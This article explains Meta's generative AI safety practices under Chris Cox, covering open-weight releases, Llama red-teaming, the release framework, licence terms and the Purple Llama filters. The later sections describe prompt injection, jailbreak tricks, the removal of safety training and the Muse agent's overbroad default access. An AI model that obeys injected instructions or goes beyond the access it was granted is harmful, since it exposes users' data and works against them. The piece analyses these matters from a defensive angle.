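# Chris Cox on Meta's generative AI safeguards and responsible release practices

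## Chris Cox's role and his general position on safety and openness

Chris Cox is the chief product officer of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. From February 2023 until mid-2025 he also oversaw the teams that built its generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and speech. In those years Meta put chatbots into its apps and gave its language models away for others to run. It also developed safeguards: tests before release, licence terms, free filtering tools for developers, labels on AI-made images and limits on its chatbots. Cox explained the thinking behind these decisions most fully in two conference interviews, in May 2024 and March 2025, in which he defended openness with a reservation.

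### From thirteenth engineer to head of the AI teams

Cox graduated from Stanford in 2004 with a degree in symbolic systems and joined Facebook a year later as its thirteenth software engineer, according to his official biography, Meta's *Chris Cox*. He helped build the first versions of News Feed and became vice president of product in 2008 and chief product officer in 2014. An older official biography, Meta's *Chief Product Officer*, adds that he also served as director of human resources and was away from the company from April 2019 through May 2020, working on climate projects.

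Cox became responsible for generative AI on 27 February 2023, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for it. Ahmad Al-Dahle led the group and reported to Cox, according to *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* (Barinka, 2023). Two years later, Cox told investors that building out this team took almost all of his time (transcript in *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*, 2025). *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (Axios, 2025) describes a memo of 27 May 2025 in which Cox put the assistant and other AI features under one group and the language models under another.

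Cox lost both of the groups in his memo five weeks later, on 30 June 2025, when Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge as chief AI officer. In a memo quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (Goldman, 2025), Zuckerberg moved all of the company's "foundations, product, and FAIR teams" into the new organisation. (FAIR is Meta's long-standing AI research unit.) People with knowledge of the matter later told CNBC that Cox lost the AI division after the botched release of Llama 4 that April (*From Llamas to Avocados*, 2025).

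Meta's biography of Cox still lists Generative AI and AI Research among the organisations he leads, but it is probably out of date. Although CNBC's sources were anonymous, Zuckerberg's memo supports their account, as does Mann and Huang's January 2026 organisation chart in *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, which shows Wang reporting to Zuckerberg. In late 2025, *Meta's new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025) described friction between Wang's lab and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants. According to Sherwood News's summary of that reporting, Cox and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's team to concentrate on using Instagram and Facebook data to help train its new model, and Wang pushed back. The dispute is further evidence that Cox did not run the lab, since he would not have had to lobby a team he led.

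Cox was responsible for Meta's language models up to and including Llama 4, so he made his statements from that period as the person in charge. He does not appear to have had the same authority over later models.

### Llama, open weights and red-teaming

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. Meta offered the first version to researchers in February 2023 and released later versions for the wider developer community to download.

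A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to any input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them, making them "open weights." Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, explains that anyone can then download, inspect and modify the model instead of reaching it only through the company's own products. The company cannot monitor what people do with their copies or take the copies back.

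"Open source" is a more common phrase than "open weights", but it is inaccurate for Llama. Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which is the usual standard for the term (Fortune, December 2024). Cox has used both expressions, once together in the phrase "open source or open weights".

Nobody can undo a release of this kind, so the testing before it matters a great deal. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output before others do. Fortune's (2023) report on the Llama 2 launch described researchers attempting the uses that a developer hopes to protect the public from.

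Meta has a mixed release policy for its newer models, the Muse family from Wang's organisation. Muse Spark powers the Meta AI assistant, and in July 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that outside developers could use its newest version through an API, which lets their software query the model without having a copy of it. Nolan reported that in August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and said it planned to do the same for the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. By late September Meta was also preparing to sell Muse to businesses, according to Dina (2026) in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*.

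### The case for openness

Cox has never set out his view as a formal argument. Put together from the two interviews, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Meta, like much of Silicon Valley, grew out of open-source software.
2. Free models help people who could not have paid for them.
3. Working in the open serves safety and makes systems easier to audit.
4. Working in the open attracts the best researchers.
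5. So Meta should go on releasing its models openly, with more caution as they approach the frontier, the level of the most capable models in existence.

Both published transcripts are machine-generated, and the one attached to Bloomberg Live's *Meta's Cox on Building AI Into the Product Suite* (2024) has gaps. The gist is clear, but Cox's exact wording is less certain where no recording or news report confirms it.

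In both interviews, Cox appeals to history with the same four examples: the operating system Linux, the web server Apache, the database MySQL and the programming language PHP. He told Bloomberg that Facebook used them because young companies could not afford the commercial alternatives. This is true, and it is a decent argument that free tools help people build things, but a much weaker one about safety. A programmer can read Linux's code, find a flaw and submit a fix, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. The dangers also differ, since a criminal can use a web server to host a website but may gain a new skill from a capable language model.

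Cox did not address either difference. He did say that someone should do a "really disciplined historical analysis" of how open source has benefited various communities. That is a fair proposal, and also an admission that the history he relies on still needs that work. At Morgan Stanley he added that outsiders improve Llama in specialised areas, as they did with Linux, and that the improvements return to Meta. This supports the comparison as a point about engineering.

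Cox's best example of how open models help people who cannot pay is medical. He told Bloomberg that Meta had worked with an open-source medical database on a tool that helps doctors make decisions and gives them support in local languages, and that "you don't get that if you're charging for a model". But a model can be free of charge without being open. Meta AI, for example, had 700 million monthly users in March 2025 by Cox's own figures, and none of them needed to download any weights. A company that cared only about price could offer doctors a free hosted service and keep control of the model.

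His point is stronger when it is about adapting models. Developers who have the weights can retrain a model on a neglected language or a medical specialty, and they can shrink it to run on cheap devices. Cox spoke in the same interview of developers shrinking models this way. But the users he named at Morgan Stanley were Zoom, Shopify, Spotify and the Mayo Clinic, all of which can afford software. He also cited more than 800 million downloads of Llama, though that figure doesn't show how many went to people with no other option.

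Cox said surprisingly little about safety and auditability. At Morgan Stanley, he said that openness attracts talented people who believe in it "for safety reasons, for geopolitical reasons, for auditability reasons", and that this is "kind of why" Meta had stood behind it. Read strictly, that is a claim about recruitment. He plainly shares the belief, but he did not explain how publishing a model makes anyone safer.

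Others have explained that outsiders who hold a model can study it, find faults that its maker missed, and use it for defence. When Zuckerberg published an essay on open-source AI in August 2026, Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future argued that shared access matters for protection when AI can help people hack voting systems and benefits infrastructure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lane also called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day", so his agreement on this point carries more weight.

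People who can inspect an open model can also alter it, and their changes can remove the restraints its maker trained into it. In a November article on Llama, Fortune (2024) described open models as generally more transparent but potentially easier to abuse. At LlamaCon, Meta's developer event in spring 2025, Cox said that thousands of developers were making tens of thousands of derivative models, according to AEI (2025). He meant this as good news, and it was for developers, but the number of models also makes misuse harder to manage. Meta's pre-release tests examine the model it publishes, so they provide little information about versions that others retrain later. When Bloomberg asked about Chinese use of Llama, Cox replied that the licence forbids misuse and gives Meta some legal recourse.

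An auditor can use a model's weights to test what the model does, but the weights don't come with a list of the data it was trained on, which is what matters for many complaints about privacy or copyright.

Of the four claims, the one about talent is the easiest to check and has held up worst. Only three of the 14 researchers named on the 2023 paper that introduced Llama were still at Meta in May 2025, according to McKay's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus*. Many had gone to the French company Mistral. Their departures show that openness did not keep them at Meta, but not that researchers are indifferent to it, since Mistral also releases open models. The next wave of recruits is harder to reconcile with Cox's claim. CNBC reported that leaders and highly paid hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs questioned the open strategy and favoured a more powerful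 proprietary model, so the chance to publish weights probably did not draw them to Meta.

### Where the caution begins

Cox told Bloomberg that he was not "a complete zealot" about open source and that Meta was trying to engage in it responsibly. He also acknowledged arguments for restraint, "especially as models get closer to the frontier" and as investment rises.

The profile of Cox that accompanies the Bloomberg transcript quotes him as making a stronger concession, that "there just needs to be more scrutiny on open source". Those words do not appear in the transcript, which at that point reads only "there are arguments there". The transcript has gaps, so he may well have said them, but without the recording it is safer to rely on the milder wording.

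Even in the milder wording, Cox gave no threshold for how close to the frontier is too close, and he named no test result that would lead Meta to withhold a model. One of his two triggers, cost, is not obviously about safety, because a model that costs more to train is more expensive to give away whether or not it is more dangerous.

His later remarks make the reservation harder to interpret. Meta had released Llama 3 about three weeks before he spoke to Bloomberg. Ten months after that interview, at Morgan Stanley, he proudly described the release as having been "at the frontier with open weights". If so, Llama 3 was already the kind of model that called for extra caution, and Meta published it. That is consistent if the extra caution meant more testing, but then the reservation concerns how Meta prepares a release and does not establish when Meta would withhold one.

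Zuckerberg came closer than Cox to saying that some models should stay closed. In July 2025, after Cox's teams had moved to Wang, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as CNBC noted that December. A year later he was again arguing for open American models. Neither position is evidence of what Cox meant in his own statements.

### Transparency and control over training data

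Cox was more definite about data. Asked at Bloomberg whether regulators were right to look into models trained on what users post, he said the most important things were transparency about which data companies use, and then control. He conceded that the industry, including Meta, needed to improve on transparency. On control, he said Meta honours "no AI" tags and robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated visitors to leave certain pages alone. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and the transcript contains no evidence beyond Cox's word that Meta complies.

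In the same interview he said that Meta doesn't train on "private stuff" or on what people share with their friends, but "we do train on things that are public". The machine transcript omits this passage. PetaPixel's *Meta is Using Your Instagram Photos to Train its 'Amazing' AI Image Generator* (2024) quotes it, alongside a post from Bloomberg's own account with nearly the same words. He was explaining why Meta's image generator was good, which he said was largely because it had been trained on Instagram.

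The substantial objection is that this control belongs to publishers, and most of the people whose work Meta uses are not publishers. Photographers who post on Instagram cannot edit its robots.txt file the way a newspaper can edit its own. They can make their accounts private, but PetaPixel observed that they need public accounts to find work. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers in Britain told the site that her members' work seemed to be "simply there for the taking", and asked for permission and payment as well as disclosure.

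Events over the following year supported the objection. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train on British users' data after the country's privacy regulator asked it to, according to the ICO's *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). That September Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, in effect told an Australian government inquiry that Meta would let users opt out only where the law required it, according to Lazzaro's *Australian lawmakers force Meta to admit only regulation will force it* (2024). In April 2025 the company announced that it would resume training on the public posts and comments of adults in the European Union after pausing this work the year before, according to the Associated Press' *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025).

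Cox said at Bloomberg that the guardrails for institutions would need further refinement. He offered no equivalent for individual users, and where they gained some control, regulators obtained it for them.

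## Testing before release, the Responsible Use Guide and the Llama licence

When Cox told Bloomberg that Meta was trying to be responsible about open source, he described only one safeguard on Llama, its licence. Most of the public evidence about testing and the advice Meta gives developers comes from company documents. Several date from the years when Cox was responsible for Llama, but they are company statements rather than his own.

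### How Meta tested Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta released two versions of Llama 2 in July 2023. The pretrained version was trained only to predict the next word in a text. The fine-tuned version had extra training to make it safer in conversation. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) outlines this extra training. Trainers showed the model examples of good answers. People also ranked its answers from best to worst, and Meta used the rankings to build a scoring model that guided further training, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Red-teamers attacked the model in repeated rounds.

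The Llama 2 research paper, by Touvron and colleagues, reports that more than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and misinformation. They tested the model in areas such as criminal planning, human trafficking and unqualified medical advice. Meta used their findings to train the model further, then had them attack it again. For the smallest model, the average number of forbidden answers each tester obtained per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

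That is real progress, and the measure is sensible because it reflects how much work an attacker has to do. It also means that a patient amateur could still succeed in an afternoon. The figure applies only to the fine-tuned version, but Meta also published the pretrained version and recommended that developers tune it themselves.

For Llama 3, in April 2024, Meta (2024) described a similar cycle of testing and retraining. Internal and external experts red-teamed the model, and evaluators tested it for risks including weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation. They also used CyberSecEval, Meta's own cybersecurity tests. Where the model failed, trainers showed it safe answers to risky prompts, collected more human ratings and ran the tests again. Llama 2 had sometimes refused harmless questions, and Meta wanted to correct this too. It wanted Llama 3 to explain how to "kill a computer program"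 while still refusing to help kill a neighbour.

Meta gave no failure rates in that account. The research paper on Llama 3, published in July, is more informative. In one experiment, 62 Meta volunteers attempted hacking challenges, first with only the internet and then with the largest Llama model added. The model gave them no significant advantage. This is a better test than counting bad answers because it measures whether the model makes a person more dangerous.

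In April, Meta was still training its largest model, which had about 400 billion weights, and promised to decide "when, whether, and how" to release it after safety evaluations. It published the model in July. Meta therefore made one release conditional on testing, a stronger commitment than Cox offered in his interview that May, but it did not say beforehand which results would have stopped the release.

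### How Meta tests its models now

Meta began to fill that gap in February 2025 with its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for deciding whether a highly capable model is safe to develop and release. In April 2026, Meta expanded the framework and renamed it the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The current version covers only catastrophes: chemical and biological attacks, the most damaging kinds of cybercrime, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. Meta handles lesser harms through other processes.

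Evaluators usually begin with a version of the model that has no safeguards, and they may even train it never to refuse, in order to find the upper limit of what it can do. Two executives, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, then assign it a risk level:

| Risk level | When it applies | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any of the disasters Meta has mapped out | Release it |
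| High | Releasing the model could substantially contribute to one | Release it only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continued development could itself contribute to one, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Continue development only if the risk is acceptable, and release only on the same condition as for high risk |

Under its rules on hacking, for example, Meta sets the model simple exercises, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds less than 75 percent of the time in every category, it stays at the lowest risk level. If it does better in any category, Meta treats it as high risk and may not release it until evaluators have tried harder exercises. Breaking into a corporate-scale network without setting off an alarm would confirm the high rating.

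Cox's remarks did not include these thresholds, and Meta deserves credit for publishing them, but some are rather lenient. In Meta's example for biological weapons, a model passes if it refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use known tricks to get round its refusals. Meta says it may set higher thresholds for more dangerous models. It has no fixed set of tests for every model because the science is still at an early stage. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to compare releases.

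The rules are stricter for open weights. Evaluators must consider adversaries who can alter a model by further training, and must try such training themselves to see how capable the model becomes. Meta therefore now has to take some account of altered copies when it tests a published model, at least where the danger is catastrophic.

Wang makes the final decision on releases. As chief AI officer, he also runs the laboratory that builds the models, so he has an obvious interest in approving them. The framework provides for compliance reviews and board oversight, but these do not remove his conflict of interest.

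The first model to go through the new process was Muse Spark, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a closed model and a turn away from Meta's open strategy. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company tested the model on thousands of scenarios designed to find weaknesses, both before and after adding safeguards. Automated systems monitor live traffic for problems the tests missed. Meta also changed its training to teach the model the reasons behind its safety rules, so that it could apply them to unforeseen situations.

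Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable for the model's use inside Meta AI, where the company can monitor it and change its safeguards. That conclusion would not apply to a release of the weights, and under the framework Meta would have to update the report before relying on it to release them.

Meta used at least one outside test. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes how Meta's scientists ran PropensityBench, a set of high-stakes scenarios, before the launch. Researchers at the university developed the test with Scale AI, Wang's former company, so it was not entirely independent.

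The next hard case may be Muse Wonder, which Meta released in October 2026. The testing firm Vals ranked it first on cybersecurity tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). At launch, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). The stricter rules on open weights exist for the kind of model that leads the field in hacking.

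### The delayed Muse agent

Meta's clearest claim to have put safety ahead of speed concerns the Muse agent, an assistant app launched in September 2026 that can carry out tasks for its users. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies coordinate a slowdown. Zuckerberg rejected the idea. He replied that Meta had already delayed Muse by several months to make it safe and secure, and that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

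A delay of months is a serious disadvantage when competition is this close, and if it happened for the reason Zuckerberg gave, it is better evidence of restraint than any policy document. But the results were mixed. By mid-November, Meta employees were complaining about the app in internal posts quoted in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Muse had sent one man the balances of two bank accounts among its usual messages about fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the accounts were someone else's. Another employee got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

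The bank balances may have been another user's data, or Muse may have made them up, as it had information about purchases. The Signal case is easier to explain and more damaging to Zuckerberg's claim. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but not from an app that reads the notification. Somebody chose that default, and several months of safety work should have been enough time to reconsider it.

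### The Responsible Use Guide, step by step

Meta can test its own products before launch and fix them afterwards. When other companies build products with Llama, Meta advises them through its *Responsible Use Guide*, whose 2024 version covers Llama 3.1. Suppose a developer called Maya wants to use that model to build a homework helper for twelve-year-olds.

1. **Choose the use case.** Maya decides what the product is for and who could come to harm. Her users are children, so a wrong answer about medicine or a sexual conversation would be much worse than in an office tool.
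2. **Set content policies.** She writes down what the helper may discuss. A ban on anything related to fraud would stop it from explaining a Ponzi scheme to a pupil who is studying one. Meta uses this very question to show that safety and helpfulness pull against each other, and it leaves the balance to the developer.
3. **Fine-tune the model.** She trains Llama on sample questions with suitable answers, checking them for bias. If she uses real pupils' essays, she should later test whether the model repeats private details from them.
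4. **Evaluate it.** She runs standard safety tests and recruits red-teamers from varied backgrounds. For this product, teachers would be an obvious choice.
5. **Filter what goes in and what comes out.** A list of banned words is simple, but it might block a biology lesson. A classifier, which judges the meaning of a message, works better and is harder to build. Meta suggests its own free one, Llama Guard.
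6. **Tell users and listen to them.** Maya tells the children that they are talking to a machine, gives them a button for reporting bad answers, and reads the reports.

The guide's advice is sound, and a small company without safety staff would learn a good deal from it. Meta's account of the Llama 3 launch says the company followed the main steps itself when it built Meta AI. But almost all of the advice is optional. Maya can skip the red-teaming, leave out the filters and launch next week, and Meta would probably never know. If she offers the helper in Polish, which is not one of the eight languages Llama 3.1 supports, she is responsible under the guide for its safety in Polish, but nobody checks her work.

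The think tank New America has objected that this approach places great trust in developers. Meta answers that some protections work only when the developer applies them. That is true, since Meta cannot know that Maya's users are twelve. But Meta could still have made a few of the steps, such as basic testing for products aimed at children, a condition of the licence instead of leaving them all voluntary.

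### What the licence forbids

The binding rules are in the licence and its acceptable use policy. The policy for Llama 3 prohibits illegal uses, such as child exploitation and human trafficking, and uses that risk death or injury, including weapons development, military applications and espionage. It also prohibits deception, including fraud, disinformation and passing off the model's output as human work. Developers must tell their users about any known dangers of the system. The policy therefore gives some legal force to Maya's notice to the children, but not to her red-teaming.

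Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies, so enforcement depends on tips, and the 2023 guide lists an email address for reporting violations. If Meta learns of a breach, it can end the developer's licence, and the developer must then stop using Llama and delete it. Meta can also sue in California courts under state law. These are serious threats to an American company with customers and a reputation, but a fraudster working under a false name has little reason to worry about them. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can at least close the fraudster's account.

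### Cox's answer on China

This weakness is the background to Cox's most specific public statement about Llama's safeguards. In May 2024, Bloomberg interviewers cited Chinese state media reports that the country's start-ups were using Llama widely. They asked Cox how widely it was used there and whether Meta needed guardrails against harmful use.

Cox agreed that the technological race between China and the West mattered a great deal, and said that Meta took part in advisory councils on AI and national security. In Bloomberg Live's transcript, he says of the Llama licence that "it doesn't just say go use it however you want", and that Meta wrote its guardrails in consultation with advisers on national security, cybersecurity and public health. He concluded, "So we do have some legal recourse."

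In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use that they had built on an early Llama model. When the paper attracted international attention that November, Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It added that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

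Cox was right that the licence contained rules against such use, and Meta correctly said they had been broken. But the legal recourse was nearly useless here. A Californian court has no practical way to make a Chinese military institute delete a file, and Meta does not appear to have sought such an order. Cox fairly claimed only "some" recourse, but the question was about keeping Llama from harmful use in China, and a right to sue people beyond the reach of the courts does very little to prevent that.

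Meta's second argument is stronger. Llama 2 was well behind the best models by then, and the paper does not show that ChatBIT gave the Chinese military anything it could not have got elsewhere. But this argument is a defence of releasing weak models, and it becomes less convincing as models improve, which is when Cox himself saw arguments for restraint.

In the same month, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use so that American defence agencies and their contractors could work with Llama without breaching its licence. ChatBIT's researchers had used the model without permission.

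### Removed safeguards and outside grades

A licence matters more when the technical safeguards are weak, and researchers have repeatedly shown that people can strip the safety training from a model they have downloaded. This limits the value of Meta's work teaching Llama 2 and Llama 3 to refuse. The best reply is that safety training still protects users of ordinary products, like the children using Maya's homework helper, because most developers don't want to remove it. The risk from a determined attacker depends on whether the underlying model has dangerous abilities. Meta's current framework is built around that question, unlike most of its early tests of Llama.

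The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, has a panel of experts grade the leading companies on their safety practices. The panel gave Meta an F in December 2024 and a D in both editions of 2025. The institute is not a neutral party, but its panel gave several of Meta's American rivals clearly better marks on the same criteria. All three grades came before the expanded framework and the Muse Spark report, so they do not reflect Meta's most detailed work on testing, but they do cover Cox's last months in charge of Llama.

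## The Purple Llama tools and what they can filter

Cox announced Purple Llama in a December 2023 post, one of his few public statements about a particular safeguard. He described it as a set of tools to help developers deploy language models responsibly. He explained that the name combines red and blue, the security terms for attack and defence. The post's text comes from an aggregator's copy, so the gist is more certain than the exact wording.

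Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) gives almost the same explanation, that generative AI calls for both "attack (red team) and defensive (blue team) postures". The overlap is so close that Cox was probably passing on company text, so his post shows that he publicly backed the project but little about what he thought the tools could do. He was responsible for the work as a manager. Llama Guard's developers belonged to Meta's generative AI group, and their paper thanks Ahmad Al-Dahle, who reported to Cox, as an executive sponsor.

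The first release had two main parts. Llama Guard is a filter that a developer can put around a chatbot. CyberSecEval is a set of tests, so it can expose a problem in a model but cannot block anything.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is itself a language model. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, describe how they built it from the smallest version of Llama 2, mainly to keep it cheap to run. A check works like this:

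1. The developer's software gives Llama Guard a list of harm categories, with a description of what each one covers. The original list had six: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.
2. The software adds the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply.
3. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", it adds the code of the category.
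4. The software can also read off how probable Llama Guard considered the answer "unsafe". It blocks the message if that probability is above a threshold the developer has chosen.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning, so a filter that checked only questions would have let the exchange through.

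Checking replies can also avoid blocking messages that need an answer. If a pupil tells Maya's homework helper that he wants to hurt himself, a filter on incoming messages may end the conversation. A filter on replies lets the chatbot give him a helpline number and steps in only if the answer is bad. Developers can use both filters. According to Meta's description of Llama Guard 4, the current version, reproduced by the chipmaker NVIDIA, filtering the input prevented more violations in some internal tests but also caused more refusals.

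The threshold involves a similar choice, because a low one catches more harmful messages but also blocks more innocent ones. Maya would want it low, while a company selling a writing tool to crime novelists would want it much higher.

Developers can also rewrite the categories, which is a real advantage of an open model. The moderation services that Inan and colleagues compared with Llama Guard each enforced a fixed policy and were available only through the provider's servers. A hospital can run Llama Guard on its own machines, give it different rules, and retrain it on its own examples. When the researchers retrained it on ToxicChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Llama Guard, which came from Cox's own organisation, is a better example of how openness can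 serve safety than any he gave in his interviews.

### From test scores to ordinary traffic

To train and test the first version, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research. They had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team then labelled 13,997 prompts and replies. The researchers used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

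The main score summarises the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect result. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation tool.

That gap overstates Llama Guard's advantage, because Meta had trained it on the same categories it used for the test and OpenAI had not trained its tool on them. The results on other people's data are more informative. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.856. On ToxicChat, before any retraining, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's tool scored 0.588. Llama Guard was a competitive filter for 2023, and its makers were open about its limits. They had trained it almost entirely in English, and only 89 of their labelled prompts concerned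 self-harm.

Harmful prompts also made up nearly half of the test's labelled prompts, a far larger share than most products see. When harmful prompts are rare, even a good filter's flags are mostly false alarms.

Suppose users send 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmful messages blocks 90 and misses 10. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 harmless messages, it blocks another 198. More than two thirds of the messages it blocks are therefore harmless, although both of its error rates look low.

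Llama Guard 4's error rates are considerably higher. On Meta's in-house test of replies in English, it caught 69 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the harmless ones, according to the launch post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Applied to the same imaginary traffic, those rates give this result:

| | Illustrative filter | Llama Guard 4's English rates |
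|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 69 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 31 |
| False alarms | 198 | 1,089 |
| Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 31% | 6% |

The figures in the right-hand column are probably too pessimistic. A test set tends to include difficult borderline cases, while most real messages to a homework helper are about ordinary schoolwork. Meta also gave every category equal weight, however rare. But a developer who assumed the filter caught nearly everything would still be badly mistaken.

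Its recall was even lower outside English, at 43 percent across seven languages including French, Hindi and Spanish. That was two points lower than for Llama Guard 3. For prompts with a single image, recall was 41 percent, a clear improvement. Polish was not one of the seven languages, so Maya has no figure from Meta if she offers her helper in Polish.

Outsiders have found similarly uneven results. Red Hat AI, part of a business software company, ran Llama Guard 4 on public test sets to see how much accuracy a compressed copy would lose. The original caught 93 percent of the harmful requests in one set, 78 percent in another and 71 percent of the harmful statements in a third. The compressed copy did about as well, which helps developers with limited hardware. These three sets contain only harmful text, so they don't measure how often the filter blocks harmless messages. On BeaverTails,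 a much larger set that mixes safe and unsafe material, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that falls if either precision or recall is poor.

A filter's results also depend heavily on whose rules it applies. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested the two oldest versions of Llama Guard on cases drawn from the EU's AI Act. The first averaged an F1 of 0.13 and the second 0.48, with scores for individual rules ranging from 0.05 to 0.82. A competing filter, LLM Guard, averaged 0.51, so the difficulty is not unique to Meta. Meta did not build Llama Guard to enforce European law, and a company that needs a filter for that purpose would have to adapt it and test it again.

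Meta warns that some of the filter's 14 current categories, such as defamation, intellectual property and elections, may require up-to-date facts that the filter lacks. It recommends more complex systems for uses where those categories matter. The filter may therefore be unable to tell a true polling date from a false one, even though it covers elections.

### What CyberSecEval measures

CyberSecEval tests whether models that write code produce insecure code or help criminals. To build the insecure-code test, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, searched open-source programs for 50 kinds of insecure practice. In one version of the test, a model receives the ten lines before a risky passage and has to continue the code. In the other, it receives a written request for code that does the same job. A program with 189 rules then checks the model's answer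 for insecure practices.

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from Meta and OpenAI, which produced insecure code 30 percent of the time on average. The models that were better at coding tended to produce it more often. The researchers suspected that a model which learns more from existing code also learns more of its insecure practices. If so, developers could not count on a more capable model to write safer code.

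People who checked a sample of answers by hand found that 96 percent of the code the checking program flagged was insecure, but that the program missed about a fifth of the insecure code. The true share of insecure answers may therefore have been somewhat above 30 percent. However, the program looks for risky coding habits, not all of which create a hole that an attacker can use.

For the second risk, the researchers gave each model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and had another language model judge the answers. On average, the models complied with 53 percent. This number is harder to interpret because some of the requests included a professional reason, such as security testing. Real security testers do make such requests, so a model that refused all of them would be less useful to defenders.

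Other researchers have adopted the coding tests. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) used them to check that models trained to reason about security had not also learned insecure coding practices. Meta hoped for this kind of benefit when it gave the tests away. A shared test also makes it harder for a company to choose its own test to make its models look good.

### Prompt injection and the later tools

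The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison identified a serious omission in the launch material, which barely addressed prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone puts instructions in a web page or email, and a chatbot that reads them may obey them instead of its user. Willison (2023), in *Announcing Purple Llama*, complained that the material mentioned prompt injection only once, in the Responsible Use Guide, and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

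The mistake matters because the two problems have different victims. Someone who talks a chatbot out of its content rules is misusing it deliberately. In a prompt injection, a third party takes control of the chatbot, and the user may have done nothing except ask for a summary of a web page. Llama Guard's categories do not help much against this, since an order to forward someone's email contains no hate, sex or violence. Willison thought prompt injection was far more important than either of CyberSecEval's two subjects.

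He was right about the gap. The Llama Guard paper, in a version dated five days after his post, mentions prompt injection, but as a weakness of Llama Guard itself. His ranking is more debatable. Insecure code was already a practical problem in 2023, when programmers were accepting a lot of code from AI assistants, while few chatbots could do much on a user's behalf. Since then, companies have given AI agents access to email, files and payments, which makes his ranking more convincing.

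Willison guessed that Meta had said little because, like everyone else, it did not know how to fix the problem. Meta's later tools are an attempt to reduce it. In Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025), the company released three on 29 April 2025, the day of its LlamaCon conference:

- **Llama Guard 4** extends the content filter to images as well as text.
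- **Prompt Guard 2** is a small classifier that looks for prompt injection and for attempts to talk a model out of its rules. It comes in two sizes, and the smaller can cut computing costs and delays by up to 75 percent with, Meta reports, little loss of performance.
- **LlamaFirewall** coordinates several such checks around one system. It also looks for insecure code and for risky exchanges with plug-ins, the outside programs that a model can call on.

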